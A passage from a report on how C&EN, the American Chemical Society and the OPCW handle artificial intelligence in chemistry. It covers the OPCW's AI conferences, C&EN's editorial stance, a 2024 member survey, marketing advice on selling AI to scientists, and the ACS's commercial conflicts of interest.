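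An OPCW slide presentation lists predicting toxicity, which is what MegaSyn did, among several potential risks. Others include faster access to information, lower technical barriers and help in disguising illicit purchases. These would apply to old weapons as much as to new ones, so the list also covers the known agents that critics consider the more likely choice. The OPCW's scientific advisers recommended that it closely monitor both the risks and the opportunities of AI in chemistry.

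The OPCW (2024) and Morocco's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention described a meeting in Rabat from October 22 to 24, 2024, as the first global conference on AI's role in implementing the treaty. Barlaman Today (2024), a Moroccan news site, reported more than 200 participants, with 46 member states represented, about a quarter of the treaty's 193 members. They discussed how AI could improve verification and chemical safety, and how terrorists and other non-state groups might misuse it. The foreign ministry of Morocco, which hosted the conference, called it a "remarkable success".

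The OPCW has also invited researchers in its member states to submit proposals to an AI Research Challenge (*What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*). In June 2025 it held a four-day seminar with the Chinese government on AI in chemical safety and security (DGE Europe, *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety*, 2025). It also has a temporary working group on AI. In October 2025, *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (Clapham and Hotchkiss, 2025), by two of its science policy staff, discussed keeping the convention robust as technology changes.

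The OPCW's annual workshop on the peaceful use of chemistry, held in Seoul, focused on AI for the first time in 2026, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). Specialists from universities, research institutes and industry took part. Industry's participation matters because companies control much of the software and many of the laboratories that an inspector would never see.

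## C&EN's position on AI and its influence on chemists

C&EN does not appear to have an official position on AI. The magazine's account of how its newsroom operates covers ethics, advertisers and the ACS but does not mention AI. It is unclear whether C&EN has rules on how its reporters may use chatbots.

C&EN's editorials have touched on AI only in passing. In the October 30, 2023, issue, Michael McCoy, then interim editor in chief, wrote about the training season at large organizations. He mentioned in one sentence, without giving an opinion, that C&EN's staff had just heard from JournalismAI, a Google-backed group that teaches newsrooms to use AI for gathering, producing and distributing news. In August 2025, Ishmael-Perkins wrote that technological change was having a "profound and far-reaching impact on media", but that editorial was about how people read the magazine, not about AI in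 chemistry.

Outside contributors, whose views are not the magazine's, have been more direct. In March 2023 C&EN printed a letter about ChatGPT from Payam Kelich and Mahesh Narayan of El Paso, Texas, which the pseudonymous blogger Chemjobber (2023) reproduced in *Uhhhhhhhhh*. Kelich and Narayan found the chatbot's ability to write abstracts and even coauthor papers "both welcome and worrisome", and wanted rules and training so that chemists would treat it like a library or a handbook. An opinion article by Juliana Jansen Ferreira had the headline "To leverage AI, chemists need to ask the right questions".

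The closest thing to a C&EN position on AI is its reporters' habit of describing a tool's limits alongside its promise. In the same October 2023 issue, reporter Laurel Oldach covered RoseTTAFold All-Atom, software that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, and wrote that it was hard to say exactly how the software worked. Oldach also quoted Lauren Porter of the National Library of Medicine, who warned that AI models are "only as good as their training set" but thought this one might be a big step.

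In a June 2025 feature, Alex Scott asked whether AI would create or eliminate chemists' jobs. According to Chemspeed's summary (2025), developers expected AI to produce a wave of new compounds that chemists would have to test. Pessimists expected traditional chemists to become less useful, and jobs at chemical companies to disappear first because those companies face the most pressure to cut costs.

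Together with the 2018 and 2025 articles about hype, these suggest that C&EN thinks AI deserves chemists' attention and that somebody should check the claims made for it. But this is an inference from a handful of articles. C&EN's summary of its 2021 article on self-driving laboratories mentioned no skeptic, and a later headline, "How AI is taking over every step of drug discovery", is not especially cautious.

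Chemistry World, the Royal Society of Chemistry's magazine, gives AI skeptics their own columns. In *Robots queuing up to fail*, the columnist expected a "continued barrage" of stories about AI breakthroughs and argued that talk of a revolution in drug discovery missed the biggest problem. *Large language models are great, but they don't speak to me* is by a writer with a reputation as an AI skeptic, who still thought the machine learning Nobel Prizes were well deserved. Chemistry World (2026) ran a column in July on whether AI could undermine belief in scientific theories, since some models make predictions from data alone.

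Chemistry World runs those columns alongside a good deal of favorable news. One version of its topic page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, listed 20 items, including ten research stories, most of them about something AI could now do, and four opinion pieces. The two magazines may therefore differ more in who voices the doubts than in their news. A columnist can say outright that a claim is wrong, while a C&EN reporter usually has to find a scientist who will say it.

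### What the ACS says about AI

The ACS has detailed rules for authors publishing in its research journals. ACS Publications' *ACS Refreshes Its Guidelines to the Ethical Publication of Chemical Research* announces revised guidelines that cover the disclosure and use of AI. Enago's *American Chemical Society AI Guidelines*, a summary last updated in April 2026, explains that authors must disclose all use of AI tools. If they used these tools to generate text or images, they must describe when and how in the acknowledgments, and they remain responsible for any errors.

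In its own statement on ethical AI, addressed to "valued customers and clients," CAS promises to use the technology with expertise and integrity. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Guiding principles for artificial intelligence* also cover how the organization uses AI in its own work and products.

None of this is a position on what chemists in general should do with AI, and the ACS does not appear to have a society-wide statement on that. It is unclear whether the ACS has a statement on dual use, or whether it ever acted on the MegaSyn team's request.

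### The 2024 survey

The best-known figures on what ACS members think of AI come from the marketing side. In the fall of 2024, the ACS surveyed members and contacts about generative AI, and BrandLab published results in *Generative AI in Science* (Cottle, Harris and colleagues, 2025). Of the respondents, 68% were concerned about ethical and legal issues, 16% felt that generative AI substantially improved their productivity, and 25% used AI chat tools more than once a month for work or research.

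Of the 530 respondents to the ethics question, 43% strongly agreed that they were concerned, 25% agreed and 17% were neutral. The other charts had from 441 to 548 respondents, and it is not clear which number belongs to which question.

If these 530 chemists had been picked at random, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. For p = 0.68 and n = 530, this is about 4 percentage points. But the formula accounts only for random sampling error. The respondents were already in touch with the ACS, and the report gives no response rate. If chemists who were worried about AI were more likely to reply, the true share could be well below 64%, and a larger survey with the same bias would not fix this.

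Since 75% of respondents used chat tools once a month or less, most people who saw no substantial productivity gain had probably used the tools too little to get one. If everyone in the 16% who did see a substantial gain was also in the 25% who used the tools more often, then 64% of those more frequent users benefited substantially. BrandLab doesn't report how the two answers overlap, so the real share could be lower, but 16% across all respondents doesn't mean that the tools didn't help the people who used them.

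The phrase "ethical and legal issues" is also very broad. Respondents could have been thinking of copyright, plagiarism, confidential company data or chemical weapons, so the survey can't show how many chemists worry about the kind of misuse that MegaSyn demonstrated.

The answers are two years old and predate the chemistry agents of 2025 and the experiments that Maria ran with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models in 2026. It is unclear whether the ACS has repeated the survey. The usage figure in particular is a poor guide to what chemists do today.

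The rest of *Generative AI in Science* covers chemical data, start-ups and the drug industry. It profiles ten young companies, including Kebotix, and contains some sensible cautions. Robert Abel of the software company Schrödinger advises skepticism toward any model that its makers have tested only on historical data, because hidden similarities between the training and test data can make the model look better than it is. The report also acknowledges that no one has yet shown that AI-designed drugs work better in patients.

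It does not discuss weapons misuse. Its introduction highlights the 68% who were concerned, but later chapters only briefly mention ethical and legal matters such as patient privacy and the difficulty of documenting for regulators how a model chose a drug.

### Selling AI to skeptics

BrandLab wanted the survey to help companies sell to chemists. *Marketing for Chemical Sciences Survey Report* (Harris and Nutting, 2025) gives marketers data on what influences chemists' buying, what they read and watch, and how they feel about generative AI. This purpose doesn't make the answers false, and BrandLab evidently didn't suppress them to please advertisers, since they were unwelcome news for many AI vendors. However, chemists' skepticism also gives those vendors a reason to pay for marketing help.

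C&EN BrandLab's *3 Strategies for Marketing AI to Scientists* estimates that 10–15% of chemists are excited about AI and suggests that start-ups target them with bold branding. It says established companies selling expensive products might do better to play AI down, because one person on a buying committee who worries about legal risks could endanger the sale. BrandLab adds that companies shouldn't lie about using AI, but "you don't need to draw undue attention to it either." A third option is to advertise AI to the enthusiasts and something different to everyone else.

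This is ordinary marketing advice, but it conflicts with the ACS's standard for researchers, who must disclose every use of AI. Chemists may not care whether a material they buy was designed with AI, but they have more reason to care about AI in software they buy, because the model's weaknesses could affect the results.

BrandLab also reported that many chemists distrust companies that use AI to create marketing content. Yet BrandLab's *Navigating Change*, an account of a science marketing event, urges marketers to use AI tools to "scale our human-first content" and warns that they will otherwise fall behind competitors.

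### The conflict of interest

The ACS makes money from AI in several ways. CAS builds AI into its databases and search tools, and BrandLab helps AI vendors reach chemists. ACS Publications also sells a license that lets companies use approved AI tools to summarize its journal articles, explain concepts and recommend research (*Accelerate Innovation with AI Summarization License Rights*). The standard license covers only human reading, and even the AI license forbids training or fine-tuning a language model on the articles.

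C&EN's journalists therefore cover a technology that their employer sells, and some stories, such as whether an AI company may train on published papers without permission, would bear directly on its income. When Knowledgespeak announced Ishmael-Perkins's appointment, it reported that the new editor would answer to Sarah Tegen, the chief publishing officer of ACS Publications, the division that sells the license. In a 2023 editorial, which Stuart forwarded, C&EN admitted that covering fields where the society has a financial interest "can be fraught."

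The interests overlap in *Generative AI in Science*, which quotes Molly Strausbaugh, a director at CAS, on the "great opportunity for training" in the division's collection of reactions. It also advertises a seven-week email series with CAS experts, so it isn't a source of independent advice on chemical data.

The defense is that BrandLab is separate from the newsroom, whose policy bars editorial staff from working on third-party content. The report's credits make that separation look less complete, because they list Sara Cottle as a writer and editor and Kay Youn as a web producer. C&EN's August 2025 masthead lists both outside the BrandLab section, Cottle as senior editor for ACS News and Youn on the creative team. The policy may not apply, since BrandLab published this report for itself rather than for an outside client, and Cottle's job was to cover the society, not AI. The shared staff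 also don't show that marketing changed any news story. But readers who rely on the separation would want to know about the overlap.

C&EN has published several articles critical of AI, which suggests that it is independent. For example, Gómez-Bombarelli's remarks about ChatGPT papers in May 2025 do not serve the interests of companies that sell chatbots.

This test is weaker than it looks, though, because some skepticism about AI is good for the ACS's business. CAS, which sells data checked by human experts, argues in a white paper that the benefits of AI depend on whether its outputs meet "the standards that chemistry demands". An article about unreliable chatbots could support that argument. An article that criticized an AI product from CAS, or the ACS's terms for using its papers, would be stronger evidence.

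One reader thought C&EN had passed such a test. In a letter that Chemjobber (2023) reposted, Daniel Erlanson of San Francisco praised the magazine's reporting for staying independent "even when it runs counter to the financial interests of CAS". Erlanson didn't name an article, and the letter dates from the staff crisis of 2022–23, before CAS added its newest AI features.

Most of C&EN's eligible staff sought to form a union in January 2026, according to the NewsGuild-CWA's *Workers at Chemical & Engineering News announce union campaign* (2026). The journalists could have used the announcement to complain of interference with their stories, but it mentioned only protecting benefits and called C&EN "the independent magazine" of the ACS. This is only mild reassurance, because staff asking their employer to recognize a union have reason to be polite. The conflict of interest is real, but no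 known AI story shows its effects.

### Has C&EN changed chemists' minds?

C&EN's circulation is large enough to reach many chemists, and some of them value it highly. The open letter of 2022, which Chemjobber (2022) excerpted in *An open letter to the members of the American Chemical Society*, called the magazine "required reading" and cited years of focus groups in which readers preferred science coverage to business, policy and especially society news. Articles on AI research are therefore part of the coverage that readers like best. This makes it plausible that they influence chemists, but readers can enjoy an article without changing their views.

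The most specific evidence of C&EN's influence on chemists comes from responses to its 2018 feature on machine learning hype. The trade site Bio-IT World pointed its readers to the article within days. The blog post *Science in the age of machine learning* praised the article's candor and concluded that machine learning was "kinda overhyped but you still need to keep up with it." The blogger, a scientist, took seriously the message that chemists need basic coding skills, and was learning Python and attending introductory lectures on machine learning. But the blogger had begun learning Python at the start of the year, and the feature came out in late August. If both happened in 2018, C&EN encouraged a decision the blogger had already made.

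Researchers also cite the magazine. The 2020 paper by Duncan and colleagues used C&EN's poll. The poll gave them a useful fact, but they had their own technical reasons for caution, so citing it doesn't show that C&EN persuaded them. It is unclear how often other papers or policy reports cite C&EN's articles on AI.

The magazine may also reach students through their teachers. An ACS Publications reading list on AI for chemistry educators includes Ferreira's opinion article and the article about AI taking over drug discovery. However, the list's compilers work for C&EN's publisher, so their choice is weak evidence of what teachers would pick themselves.

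The 2024 survey can't show whether C&EN influenced chemists' views either. Chemists' skepticism resembles the caution in many C&EN articles, but the reporters may have picked it up from the chemists they interviewed. To measure the coverage's effect, someone would have to question the same chemists before and after they read it, and compare them with similar chemists who hadn't read it.

The clearest case of a changed mind involves a C&EN journalist rather than an article. The 2023 letter recommending ChatGPT as a research aid did not convince Chemjobber, who had given up on the idea after learning that someone had emailed Laura Howes, an editor at the magazine, asking for an article she had never written. The chatbot had suggested that she was its author.
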